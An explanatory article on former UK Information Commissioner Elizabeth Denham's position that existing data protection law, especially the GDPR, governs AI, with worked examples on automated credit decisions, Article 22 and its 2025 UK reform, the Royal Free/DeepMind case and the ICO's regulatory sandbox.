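# Elizabeth Denham's position that existing data protection law governs AI

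## What did Denham say about AI and existing law?

As the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham argued that AI needed neither its own legal framework nor its own regulator, because data protection law already governed it wherever it used information about people. She headed the UK's data protection regulator from July 2016 to November 2021. Before that she worked in Canada, as Assistant Privacy Commissioner from 2007 and as Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia from 2010. In her first speech in London, *Transparency, trust and progressive data protection* (Denham, 2016), she said that people could have both privacy and innovation. She joined the law firm Baker McKenzie in January 2022 and has chaired the Jersey Data Protection Authority since October 2024.

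The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforced the UK's data protection and freedom of information laws. According to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), an announcement from DCMS, the government department for digital policy, the ICO was a "corporation sole", meaning that the Commissioner, rather than a board, held all its legal powers. ICO documents from 2016 to 2021 therefore carried Denham's authority even where her staff wrote them. Her own speeches, signed texts and oral evidence are still a better guide to her personal views.

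Data protection law covers personal data, information about a living person who can be identified from it, alone or combined with other information. The main legal duties fall on the controller, usually an organisation, which decides why and how to use the data. The ICO's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, its September 2017 submission to a House of Lords inquiry, uses a housing benefit claim as an example. Traditionally, an official works out what information the claim needs, where to get it and how to analyse it, and the computer does only what its programmers told it to. An AI system might choose the sources and the method of analysis itself. The ICO thought that the controller's responsibility might then stay the same, but that rules on transparency, fairness and relevance would become harder to apply.

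When Denham took office, the UK's data protection law was the Data Protection Act 1998, which was based on a 1995 EU directive. The EU replaced that directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it adopted in 2016 and which applied from 25 May 2018. The UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. The GDPR added much larger fines and a duty of accountability, which requires controllers to be able to prove their compliance. Denham made her main statements on AI regulation in the months before May 2018, so the "existing law" she defended was largely the GDPR, which the EU had adopted but no regulator had yet used.

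### Purpose and effects, not technology

When the Lords committee asked whether and how the government should regulate AI, the ICO said it opposed regulating AI "as a discrete topic". It argued that lawmakers should look at the purpose and effects of a use, not the technology behind it. Under this approach, which lawyers call technology-neutral, a lender owes a loan applicant fair treatment whether a clerk or a neural network assesses the application. The ICO added that data protection and other laws already covered many uses of AI.

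The ICO recognised that AI differs from ordinary software. It told the Lords that AI programs learn from data they have already analysed and adjust their outputs, so they can make significant decisions about people with little human oversight, sometimes with irreversible consequences. It argued that existing duties could address these unfamiliar risks, but it had little practical evidence. The ICO reported very few complaints about AI or automated decisions and suggested that organisations were on the whole using the technology responsibly, but conceded that the public might not know about it.

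The submission repeated a view the office had already taken in public. In *AI, machine learning and personal data* (March 2017), Pedder, the ICO's interim head of policy, answered calls for new AI rules by saying that the underlying issues had not changed: whether organisations treat people fairly, whether decisions are accurate and unbiased, and whether the processing has a legal basis. Denham made a bolder statement under her own name in the foreword to the ICO's *Big data, artificial intelligence, machine learning and data protection* (2017), where she described her office as "uniquely placed" to provide the right framework for regulating AI. The "discrete topic" phrase, by contrast, comes from an institutional text that refers to the Commissioner as "she".

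### "Fit for purpose"

Denham made the argument on 13 December 2017 at a data ethics summit held by techUK, an industry body for British technology companies. Denham (2017), in *TechUK Data Ethics Summit*, named fairness, transparency and accountability as the principles her office enforced. She called them "fit for purpose" and "technology-neutral", and said that people who wanted a new legal framework "miss the mark".

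She was defending the principles, not the 1998 Act then in force. In the same passage she accepted that the Act had struggled to keep pace with technology, including AI, and that neither it nor the 1995 directive had stopped surveillance from becoming the internet's prevailing business model. She presented the GDPR as the answer, saying legislators had drafted it for "the very purpose" of tackling opaque decision-making by machines.

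That overstates the GDPR's break with the older law. The GDPR covers every kind of personal data processing, and the ICO had told the Lords three months earlier that the older law already contained protections against automated decisions. The concession about the 1998 Act also weakens the appeal to principles that had "stood the test of time". If the Act contained sound principles but failed to restrain online surveillance, those principles were not enough, and Denham's case depended on the GDPR's stronger rights and powers succeeding where the Act had failed.

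### No AI regulator

Denham gave MPs her fullest account on 23 January 2018, in a session that appears in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018). Norman Lamb, the chair, asked whether the rules were enough to deal with biased algorithms. Denham answered that the GDPR and the Data Protection Bill then before Parliament provided the legal tools, but that "the test will be in the implementation and use of those tools".

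Lamb then asked Denham whether her office and the sector regulators together covered AI. "I do not think that we need an AI regulator," she said, because one would "confuse the landscape". Her remit covered personal data in every sector, which made the ICO "perhaps a first among equals". That description is more modest than "uniquely placed", and it left a role for the financial, communications and energy regulators and for the National Data Guardian, who oversees the use of health data.

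Some companies had told Denham that complex machine learning was too hard to explain and that regulators might as well give up. She replied that the same rules applied to AI, and that opaque algorithms using sensitive personal data to make decisions affecting people's lives would not comply with data protection law.

### Four separate claims

Her statements combine four claims that need different evidence, and she did not hold them all with the same confidence.

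The claim that the law applies to AI is the best supported of the four, since it follows from the definition of personal data. A controller that feeds information about identifiable people into an AI system is processing personal data, whatever the system does with it. Denham made this point to MPs, and each of the ICO texts starts from it. The argument does not cover AI systems that use no personal data, and the ICO told the Lords that its interest in AI lay "primarily" where personal data was involved.

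Denham told techUK, without qualification, that the principles of data protection suit AI. The reasoning is in the ICO's 2017 paper, which responds to critics who regarded data protection as a matter of notice and consent, in which an organisation tells people what it will do with their data and they agree. The critics argued that people do not read privacy notices, and that sensors and websites often collect data by observing people who do not knowingly provide it. Some concluded that regulators should stop worrying about collection and hold organisations accountable for how they use data. The ICO agreed that accountability now mattered more, and pointed out that the GDPR had made it an explicit principle. But it refused to give up transparency, because people cannot object to processing they do not know about. This is a good answer to the critics of consent, but it does less to show that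 fairness has a clear meaning inside a complex model. The ICO admitted to the Lords that applying fairness and relevance to advanced AI could be "highly challenging".

Denham was most cautious about whether her office's powers were sufficient. Under the GDPR it would be able to order an organisation to stop processing data and to fine it £17 million or 4% of its global turnover. She told MPs that this was a vast improvement, but that success would depend on having the resources and expertise to do the work. She agreed with the MP Neil O'Brien's suggestion that she was short of resources more than powers. Her office had never audited an algorithm and would need secondments and help from academics and technology companies. Her evidence supports the view that the law gave her office adequate powers, but not that it could already use them on AI.

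*The UK needs no new AI regulator.* Denham said this explicitly in the Commons session. The Lords submission opposes AI-specific rules, which is different from opposing an AI regulator, though people sometimes read it as making the same point. Parliament could pass an AI statute and leave the ICO and others to enforce it, or it could create a new body to apply existing laws. Denham objected to a new regulator on grounds of duplication, and her objection depends on her assumption that the existing regulators, working together, would leave no serious gap. Someone could accept her other three claims without accepting this one.

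### Who would do what

Denham expected the ICO to regulate AI alongside other regulators. She described to MPs a system in which the regulators would agree on general principles, with input from government and a data ethics centre, and each sector would turn them into its own standards. In finance, for example, firms could draft a code of conduct for AI, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the ICO would review it, and an outside body could check individual systems and award a seal. The ICO was looking at bringing the regulators together for this work.

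Denham rejected a single certificate for all AI, because health, finance and transport differ too much. She also did not call for compulsory certification. When Lamb asked whether financial firms would need a certificate before using an algorithm, she changed "must" to "should". The ICO had never run a certification scheme and was, she said, beginning to work out how one could operate.

Denham welcomed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government had announced in November 2017, because she thought that data protection and data ethics partly overlapped. The ICO could decide whether an AI tool treated a person or group fairly. But it would take public debate, and perhaps new legislation, to settle whether the NHS should open its patient records to wider medical research. Denham, who called herself "a creature of statute", did not think it was her place to lead that debate,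 but the centre could. It could also look ahead to new technologies and advise regulators on problems outside their powers.

Denham did not want the centre to make rulings. She said it should be "a deliberative body, not an adjudicative body", because organisations facing two sets of permissions would not know whose decisions to follow. The ICO had also asked the Lords to make sure that any new body complemented existing regulators and did not replace their functions. Although the ICO had an obvious interest in protecting its own role, the risk of confusion was real. Later in the same Commons session, the digital minister, Margot James, said that once the new bodies were independent, government departments would have to "defer to their rulings", while one of her officials spoke only of the centre giving advice.

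The government settled on an advisory role for the centre. The ICO (2018) broadly agreed with the activities that ministers proposed for it, and that December James (2018), in *Margot James speech at techUK's Digital Ethics Summit*, presented it as an expert body that would advise the government. Denham kept pressing for her office to be part of the discussion. ITPro's *The ICO wants a wider remit where data is used* reports that she told the Institute for Government, a think tank, that the regulation of personal data was "indivisible" from conversations about AI.

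### The position after Denham

John Edwards succeeded Denham in January 2022, before ChatGPT made generative AI widely known, and he kept her position. In its response to the government's 2023 white paper on AI, the ICO (2023) claimed a "central role" in AI governance on the ground that AI processing personal data falls within its remit. Simon McDougall (2023), a former ICO deputy commissioner responsible for technology, argued in *More Speed, Less Haste* that AI is a poor subject for separate regulation because it is hard to define. Denham's statements of 2017 and 2018 do not include this argument. McDougall also warned that the UK's relaxed approach could lead to hasty legislation if some new use of AI caused a panic.

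In February 2024, Edwards (2024) asked in *John Edwards speaks at IAPP's Data Protection Intensive UK* how far current law applied to AI and where the gaps might be, but he made clear that developers of generative AI had to comply with the UK GDPR's principles. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Vows to Safeguard Privacy in AI Era* (2024) reports that he saw no need for bespoke AI regulation "at this stage" and expected AI to become part of every regulator's work. He was firmer by May, when he told a technology conference in *No regulatory wild west* (Edwards, 2024) that there was "no regulatory gap" and said, "We do not consider that AI is unregulated". He also argued that each of the five AI principles in the government's white paper matched a principle of data protection. Denham had been more willing to point to questions that her office could not answer.

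The approach has also outlasted Edwards and the ICO itself. Edwards resigned in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *UK's top data and AI regulator quits in a historic first*), and on 30 September the Information Commission, which has a board, took over the ICO's role and powers unchanged. A week later, Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the regulator had persuaded ten AI developers to change how they handled data. It was turning next to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and the article quotes Richard Nevinson warning the organisations behind them that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

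## How do the GDPR's rules apply to an AI system?

In its 2017 submission to the House of Lords, the ICO gave the example of a credit reference agency that makes an automated decision to recommend that a lender refuse someone a loan. Such agencies keep records of people's borrowing and sell assessments of them to lenders. The ICO said the applicant could contact the agency, which would have to ask a "real person" to reassess the factors behind the decision, though the outcome might be the same.

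Suppose 10,000 people apply to one lender in a year. The agency's model scores them all and recommends refusing 1,000. The lender's staff look at those 1,000 cases and reverse two. The agency and the lender each decide why and how they use the applicants' data, so both are controllers.

### The principles

Each company needs a lawful basis, one of six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is the best known, but the ICO thought it a poor fit for AI. Consent has to be informed, and many people do not know what AI is or what its use implies. They can also withdraw consent, and the lender would then need a way to assess them without AI. The lender could rely instead on the need to assess people before signing a contract with them, or on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against those people's interests. The ICO told the Lords that organisations could do without consent if the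 processing was legitimate and had no detrimental effect on people. This described the test loosely, because all 998 people refused suffer a detriment, and the test is whether their interests override the lender's.

Fairness applies to the model's results as well as to the companies' conduct. Recital 71, one of the explanatory notes before the GDPR's articles, calls for appropriate statistical methods and measures against discrimination. Norman Lamb pointed out to Denham that a model can also be biased because it has too little data about an applicant's community. She answered, in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), that her office would ask how the company had satisfied itself that its training data were fair and representative. If 500 of the 10,000 applicants are recent arrivals with short credit histories, and the model recommends refusing 150 of them, their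 refusal rate is 30%, against 10% overall. The GDPR sets no figure at which such a gap becomes unfair, so the regulator has to judge each case.

Purpose limitation and data minimisation restrict which data the model can use. If the agency wanted to add social media posts, a use that the ICO expected to be controversial, it would have to show that the posts are relevant and necessary for predicting repayment, and that credit scoring is compatible with the purpose for which they were first collected. The ICO advised organisations to specify an AI system's data sources in advance and to limit how far the algorithm could change itself. Specifying the sources in advance is awkward in machine learning, because developers often learn which data are useful only by training a model on them.

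Companies must also delete data that they no longer need. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, followed an industry code that let it keep records of people's release from debt for three years, although the public insolvency register kept them for six months. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies could not keep the records longer than the register did, according to the court's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The ruling limits what any credit model can use, although it did not depend on how the agency analysed the records.

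The accuracy principle is easiest to apply to the inputs. If the agency has matched an applicant with a stranger's debts, it has to correct the record. The principle is harder to apply to a score because a score is a prediction, and someone with a predicted 20% chance of default can repay in full without proving the model wrong.

The GDPR's transparency principle requires the companies to tell applicants who is using their data, why, and who will receive it. The accountability principle, which Denham told MPs was the GDPR's most important change, makes opaque models a legal problem for the companies that use them. The ICO asked the Lords how anyone could demonstrate compliance if nobody understood how a system got from input to output.

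### The impact assessment

Denham said that the first thing her office would request when auditing an AI system was the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 of the GDPR requires one before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. It specifically includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Article 35 does not say "solely" automated, so the lender and the agency cannot avoid a DPIA by having staff approve the results. The document has to contain:

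- a description of the processing and its purposes, such as which records the model uses and what the lender does with the score;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, including whether a simpler model with less data would do;
- an assessment of the risks to applicants, such as wrongful refusal or discrimination;
- the measures that will reduce those risks, such as comparing refusal rates between groups.

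Lamb asked Denham whether her office could investigate only after a complaint. She said no, and told him that organisations building systems with high-risk or sensitive data "have to come to us" with their DPIA. That overstates the duty to consult the regulator under Article 36. Recital 84 limits the duty to high risks that the controller cannot reduce by reasonable means, and regulators read Article 36 in that way. The article itself requires consultation when the DPIA shows that the processing would create a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller to mitigate the risk". Read literally, those words could cover almost every high-risk system, which may explain her answer.

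If the lender found the 30% refusal rate in testing, retrained the model and judged for itself that no high risk remained, it could launch the system without contacting the ICO. If the lender underestimates the risk, the ICO may not see the DPIA until it audits the company or receives a complaint. When a controller does consult the ICO, the ICO normally has eight weeks to give written advice and can add six more for complex cases.

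Denham did not want to make organisations publish their data protection impact assessments, because the documents might reveal commercially sensitive details of new products. She said her office could read them, which was "a different type of scrutiny than public scrutiny". Keeping the assessments private protects trade secrets but leaves applicants and researchers dependent on a regulator that sees only some of them.

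### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU treats this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Under the court's leading judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant.

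The GDPR does not define "decision". The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), describes a decision as a conclusion that follows some evaluation of personal information. A shop's payment system that rejects a type of card is only applying a rule that a person has already set. The agency's model does more, because it evaluates each applicant's history.

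It is also clear enough that a loan refusal has a significant effect, since recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The sum can be small. In a later Austrian case, the courts applied the rules on automated decisions after a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month.

It is harder to settle whether the refusals are *solely* automated, because the lender's staff see all 1,000. Suppose their screen shows only the score and the recommendation, and they spend 30 seconds on each case. They would review the year's refusals in a little over eight hours. At 15 minutes each, they would need 250 hours, so the lender has a reason to keep the reviews short.

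Critics object that Article 22 is easy to escape because it covers only solely automated decisions. A company can call its algorithm advisory, pay someone to click "approve" and say that a human made the decision. The ICO addressed this problem in a post while Denham was Commissioner. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, the post explained that a decision can still count as solely automated if a person rubber-stamps it, and that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation.

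The 2026 draft is more specific. It says that reviewers should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result. They should do this in every case, before the decision takes effect. The lender's staff do not meet this standard because they see only the score. Their two reversals show that they had the authority to disagree, but not that they considered the other 998 cases. A low reversal rate does not prove that the review was inadequate, because staff who read every file might agree with a good model almost every time.

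In SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its clients made the decisions. The German court found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if the score did not count as a decision, neither company would have to explain the result, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender would not have the information.

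The loan example closely fits this reasoning because the lender follows the agency's recommendation to refuse in 998 cases out of 1,000, so the score would count as a decision whatever the lender's staff did afterwards. The ICO's 2017 example also placed the duty to reassess on the agency. But SCHUFA concerned a score that passed from one company to another. If the lender had built the model itself, the case would again depend on the quality of its staff's review. The judgment also does not cover a score that a reviewer takes seriously but weighs against other evidence, although the data protection principles still apply to it.

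Evidence from recruitment suggests that the objection matters in practice. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026) reports that many organisations claimed exemption from the rules on the grounds that humans reviewed decisions, but the review was often inconsistent or superficial. Applicants did not know that some decisions were automated.

If all three conditions are met, the original Article 22 allows the decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The lender would probably rely on the contract exception, but would have to explain why human underwriters could not make the decision. Decisions based on special category data, which includes health and ethnic origin, face tighter limits. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let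 the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

An applicant who does not know why a lender refused them will find it hard to contest the refusal. Denham told MPs that when a machine made a decision with a significant impact on someone, the GDPR gave that person the right to challenge it and "a right to have it explained to them". When Neil O'Brien said there was some uncertainty about this, she replied that the right would be part of UK law from May 2018, though only "in certain cases".

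The GDPR's text was less clear than Denham's answer about whether people have a right to an explanation. Article 22, on automated decisions, does not mention explanations. Under Recital 71, people should be able to obtain an explanation of a decision, but recitals only help courts interpret the articles and do not create rights. Article 15, on access to data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but does not specify whether this means how the system works in general or how it reached a particular result.

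Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions. Legislators had left it out of Article 22, and the three scholars read Article 15 as requiring only a general account of how a system worked. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that information was "meaningful" only if it helped people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. The ICO had been more cautious than Denham. It told the Lords that explaining an AI system's implications and possible outcomes might be more realistic than giving people details of the algorithm.

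The CJEU largely settled the question for the EU in the Austrian phone case. The customer's score came from the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the CJEU's summary of the referring court's account, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, but the actual profiling had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

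The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that a controller must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. Saying how far different data would have changed the result may help. The agency in the loan example might tell an applicant that two missed payments led to the refusal, and that the model would have recommended approval if there had been only one.

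Denham's conclusion was correct in EU law for decisions that Article 22 covers, but the right to an explanation comes from Article 15, and she spoke with more certainty than the text allowed in 2018. The judgment also supports her view on transparency. She asked MPs "Who needs to see code?" and argued that an individual needs an understandable explanation, while a regulator may need to inspect the training data. The court similarly held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

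Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, British courts may take into account CJEU decisions made after the end of 2020, such as SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet, but do not have to follow them. The two judgments are therefore persuasive where the UK GDPR's wording is still similar to the EU's, but the UK has since changed the wording of Article 22.

### Articles 22A to 22D

In 2021 the UK government consulted on removing Article 22, as one of its taskforces had recommended. The ICO's formal response in October suggested that ministers consider extending the article to partly automated decisions. This would have covered the lender's refusals without anyone having to establish what its staff did in their 30 seconds. In November, Denham opposed the removal of human review.

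The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which dropped the general prohibition on solely automated decisions but kept a right to human review after a decision. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change as "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

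The amended UK GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22A requires anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A controller using ordinary personal data no longer needs one of the three old exceptions to make such a decision. The lender could dismiss its reviewers, refuse all 1,000 applicants automatically and rely on its legitimate interests, if it met the other principles and put the safeguards in place.

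Article 22B keeps tighter rules for decisions based even partly on special category data. These rules might apply to a lender if an applicant lists a disability benefit as income. The lender would then need the applicant's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal reason together with a substantial public interest. The article also bars solely automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new lawful basis for approved public-interest purposes that does not require the controller to weigh people's interests.

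Article 22C requires controllers to give people information about significant automated decisions and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, interprets the duty to give information as a duty to explain the particular decision. A loan applicant might need to know what data the system used, what period it covered and which risk factors it identified. The UK may therefore reach much the same result through Article 22C as Dun & Bradstreet did, with clearer support in the text than Denham had in 2018.

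The requirement for human review is now weaker. Before the change, a lender that could not use an exception had to involve a person before refusing anyone. Now it can wait for the applicant to ask for a review. If 50 of the 1,000 asked, nobody would look at the other 950. For those who ask, the draft guidance requires a real review by someone who can change the result, and a response within a month, or up to three months for complex or multiple requests. It also tells organisations to monitor how often reviewers reverse decisions, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system.

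Ministers can adjust these rules without a new Act. Article 22D lets them specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect. For example, they could decide whether a 30-second check is enough. They can add safeguards in the same way, but cannot use that power to amend Article 22C itself.

The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they are not retroactive, so the old Article 22 still governs a refusal made the day before. The ICO's consultation on its draft guidance closed on 29 May. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous guidance will stay available until the final version replaces it, and the new text will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The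 regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described that code as forthcoming on 13 November.

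## How did Denham combine enforcement with support for innovation?

Denham argued that strict data protection makes innovation easier because people supply data only to systems they trust. In November 2021, in her last formal speech as Commissioner, she told BCS, the British professional body for computing, that AI depends on the data people feed into it. People who mistrust its results, she said, will start to block the use of their data (ICO, 2021). She called innovation and high standards "two sides of the same coin" and used the argument to defend human review of automated decisions.

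Her main statistic came from a 2021 study by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which by her account found that trust in the rules governing technology was the best predictor of whether someone believed in digital innovation's role in the pandemic response, ahead of age, education or concern about the pandemic. She also cited care.data, a plan to pool patients' GP records that NHS England abandoned in 2016, to show that people hold back when nobody explains clearly what will happen to their data. Her office, the ICO, had made a similar case to the Lords in 2017, citing surveys in which only one in four UK adults trusted businesses with their personal information and 55% of consumers found AI "creepy".

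The 2021 study, as Denham described it, shows only a correlation. People who trust the rules may trust institutions in general, and believing in digital innovation is not the same as sharing data. The survey about businesses even suggests the opposite, since most people who did not trust companies with their information kept using them. The care.data example is better evidence because patients could opt out. Denham's argument is strongest where people can refuse to share their data. A loan applicant who withholds a credit history will probably get no loan, however little they trust the lender.

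### Royal Free and DeepMind

Patients of the Royal Free, a London NHS trust, had no real chance to object when the trust gave their records to DeepMind, Google's AI company. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, DeepMind began in November 2015 to process about 1.6 million partial records, which contained identifiable information about people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. DeepMind used the records to test the safety of Streams, a mobile app that alerts clinicians when test results show signs of acute kidney injury. Streams did not yet depend on AI. DeepMind's *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* presents AI-powered alerts as a possible later addition.

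In July 2017 the ICO found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. It rejected the argument that patients had implicitly consented because testing the app was part of their direct care. Someone who had gone to the emergency department would not have expected an outside company to use their records to test an app. Digital Health's *Royal Free and Google DeepMind trial did not comply with DPA* lists breaches of four of the Act's eight principles. These include the ban on using excessive data and the duty to respect people's rights, which the trust breached because patients could not object to a test they did not know about.

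Denham added two criticisms in the ICO blog post *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*. The trust had not persuaded her that it needed to disclose 1.6 million records to test an app, and it carried out a privacy impact assessment, the forerunner of the DPIA, only after DeepMind had the data.

She asked the trust to sign an undertaking, a formal promise to change. As set out in ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had to:

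- establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials;
- explain how it would meet its duty of confidence to patients in future trials;
- complete a privacy impact assessment;
- commission an audit, which Denham could publish.

The hospital was responsible because it was the controller. DeepMind was a processor, a company that handles data on a controller's instructions, and the 1998 Act imposed duties only on controllers. The GDPR has since given processors some duties too.

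Denham could have fined the trust up to £500,000, but only if its failure was likely to cause substantial damage or distress. In *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, the law firm A&O Shearman doubted that the failure met that test. The firm also noted that the undertaking let the trust keep using the data for Streams.

This outcome suited Denham's argument. She wrote that the shortcomings were avoidable and that she was confident the trust could correct them and continue its work. DeepMind's *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* confirms that the audit followed. But the undertaking was a weak deterrent. Mishcon de Reya's *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017) pointed out that it came a year after the ICO learned of the transfer. DeepMind admitted underestimating the rules on patient data but faced no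 sanction.

### The regulatory sandbox

Denham advised other NHS trusts to assess the privacy risks while they were still planning a project. From 2019 her office offered help at that stage through a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator advises selected organisations while they develop a new product or service. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021), the office consulted in autumn 2018, opened applications in March 2019 and chose ten of 65 applicants. Applicants had to show that their product used personal data in an innovative way, would benefit the public and raised a question with no clear answer in data protection law. Heathrow Airport, for example, wanted to use facial recognition at check-in and boarding.

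The Sandbox was free. After an initial visit, ICO staff agreed a plan with each participant. According to the ICO's *What will be included in our bespoke Sandbox plan*, staff could give informal advice at each stage of the design, walk through how the product would use data, review its data protection impact assessment and run workshops with the developers. The ICO planned for participants to stay no more than a year, but the pandemic delayed the work. Nine of the ten participants left between June 2020 and March 2021.

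Participants also received what the ICO called "comfort from enforcement". For example, in its *Gambling Commission outcome letter*, the ICO told the Commission, a later participant, that it would not expect to take formal action if the Commission accidentally broke the law while developing its product, provided the Commission reported the breach immediately, stopped the processing and dealt with any concerns promptly.

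This promise concerned how the ICO would use its discretion, and it gave no immunity. The ICO's *Sandbox terms and conditions* say that participants must still comply fully with the law, that the ICO's advice does not bind the courts or the ICO, and that taking part does not affect other people's rights. A firm that withholds important information is more likely to face enforcement. CIPL (2018), a think tank with corporate members, had warned during the consultation that the law did not explicitly provide for a sandbox and that firms would worry about enforcement and commercial secrets. The lack of an explicit legal basis helps explain why the ICO could not offer more.

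### Onfido's work on bias

Onfido, a British company, checks identities for banks and other businesses. A customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and Onfido's software estimates whether the two faces match. The company joined the sandbox in July 2019 because it thought the software probably did not work equally well for everyone.

To measure the bias, Onfido had to sort faces into groups, so it labelled images by the country that had issued the document. This created a legal problem because the ICO thought the labels would probably reveal racial or ethnic origin and so count as special category data. In its *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020), the ICO advised Onfido that it could probably rely on an exception in the Data Protection Act 2018 for monitoring equality of opportunity. The exception does not allow a company to use the labels for decisions about particular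 people.

The ICO also concluded that Onfido was a processor when it checked someone's identity for a bank, but probably a controller when it combined images from many clients to train its own software. Onfido therefore needed its own lawful basis for the training, and the ICO suggested legitimate interests. The question of Onfido's role was not in the original plan, but it matters to any AI supplier that improves its product with its clients' data.

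Onfido's researchers Bruveris, Gietema and colleagues described their technical work in *Reducing Geographic Performance Differentials for Face Recognition* (2020). They took a model trained on public photographs and trained it further on 6.8 million of Onfido's pairs of selfies and documents. Only 0.5% of the pairs included African documents, while 61% included European ones. The researchers set the software to make one false match in every 100,000 comparisons between a selfie and a stranger's document. At that setting, the extra training cut rejections of genuine customers from over 20% to 0.6%, but it widened the gaps between continents. When the selfie and the document both came from Africa, the software made about one false match in 1,000 comparisons, 63 times the European rate.

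The researchers then trained the model on African and Asian faces more often. One version gave these faces three times the weight of others, while another kept adjusting the weights towards the continents with the most false matches. These methods cut the gap between Africa and Europe from 63-fold to 2.5-fold without any new images. However, wrongful rejections rose slightly in a version balanced by country, and the gap between women and men widened even though false matches fell for both.

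A false match lets one person pass as another, so the original gap put holders of African documents at greater risk of impersonation. The ICO's report focuses more on whether people from all backgrounds can access services. The ICO did not test the software. It concluded that Onfido had probably complied with the law while "reportedly" reducing the bias significantly.

Onfido left the sandbox with a clearer legal footing for its research, and the ICO used what it had learned about AI suppliers in its guidance. They made less progress on telling people what was happening. Many of the customers of Onfido's clients never saw its name, because the clients put their own branding on the selfie screen. Onfido required its clients by contract to tell customers about the training. The ICO called this a "substantial effort" and identified no further steps, although its ruling against the Royal Free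 had depended partly on whether people knew who was using their data.

### Few places and close relationships

One objection to the sandbox is that it helps very few organisations. The ICO admitted ten organisations in the first phase and reported on another 14 in 2024. The ICO's *Latest news* lists ten more entrants between November 2023 and February 2026, which makes at least 34 in six and a half years.

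The ICO answers that other organisations benefit from the published exit reports and from better guidance. According to its *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report 2024*, working with Yoti, a company that estimates people's ages from their faces, led the ICO to amend its definition of when biometric data count as special category data. That change affects every organisation that uses such data. The ICO's argument is persuasive for questions that many companies share, but a small firm with an unusual problem still has to pay a lawyer for advice.

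Critics can also object that the sandbox brings the regulator too close to companies it may later have to punish. Meta joined in July 2024, although it could easily afford its own legal advice. The ICO's terms address this risk by ruling out any endorsement and preserving its power to take enforcement action. But the ICO also lets participants comment on a draft of their exit report, and much of its evidence that the sandbox works comes from them. In the 2024 report, all eight participants who answered a survey said they better understood what the law required, and two estimated they had saved between £100,000 and £499,999. These answers show that the service is useful to companies, but they don't measure whether the public is better protected.

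### Guidance, audits and certificates

Most organisations had to rely on published guidance. Denham told MPs in 2018 that her office was working with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, on ways to explain complex systems. The two bodies published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in May 2020. The guidance distinguishes kinds of explanation, such as the reasons for a decision and who is responsible for it.

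Broader guidance on AI and data protection followed in July 2020, after two years of research by Reuben Binns and the ICO's AI team. In *ICO launches guidance on AI and data protection*, McDougall said it contained best practice and technical measures for reducing risks such as discrimination and weak security. He was also responsible for a framework for auditing the use of personal data in machine learning, which Denham's office had never done when she spoke to MPs.

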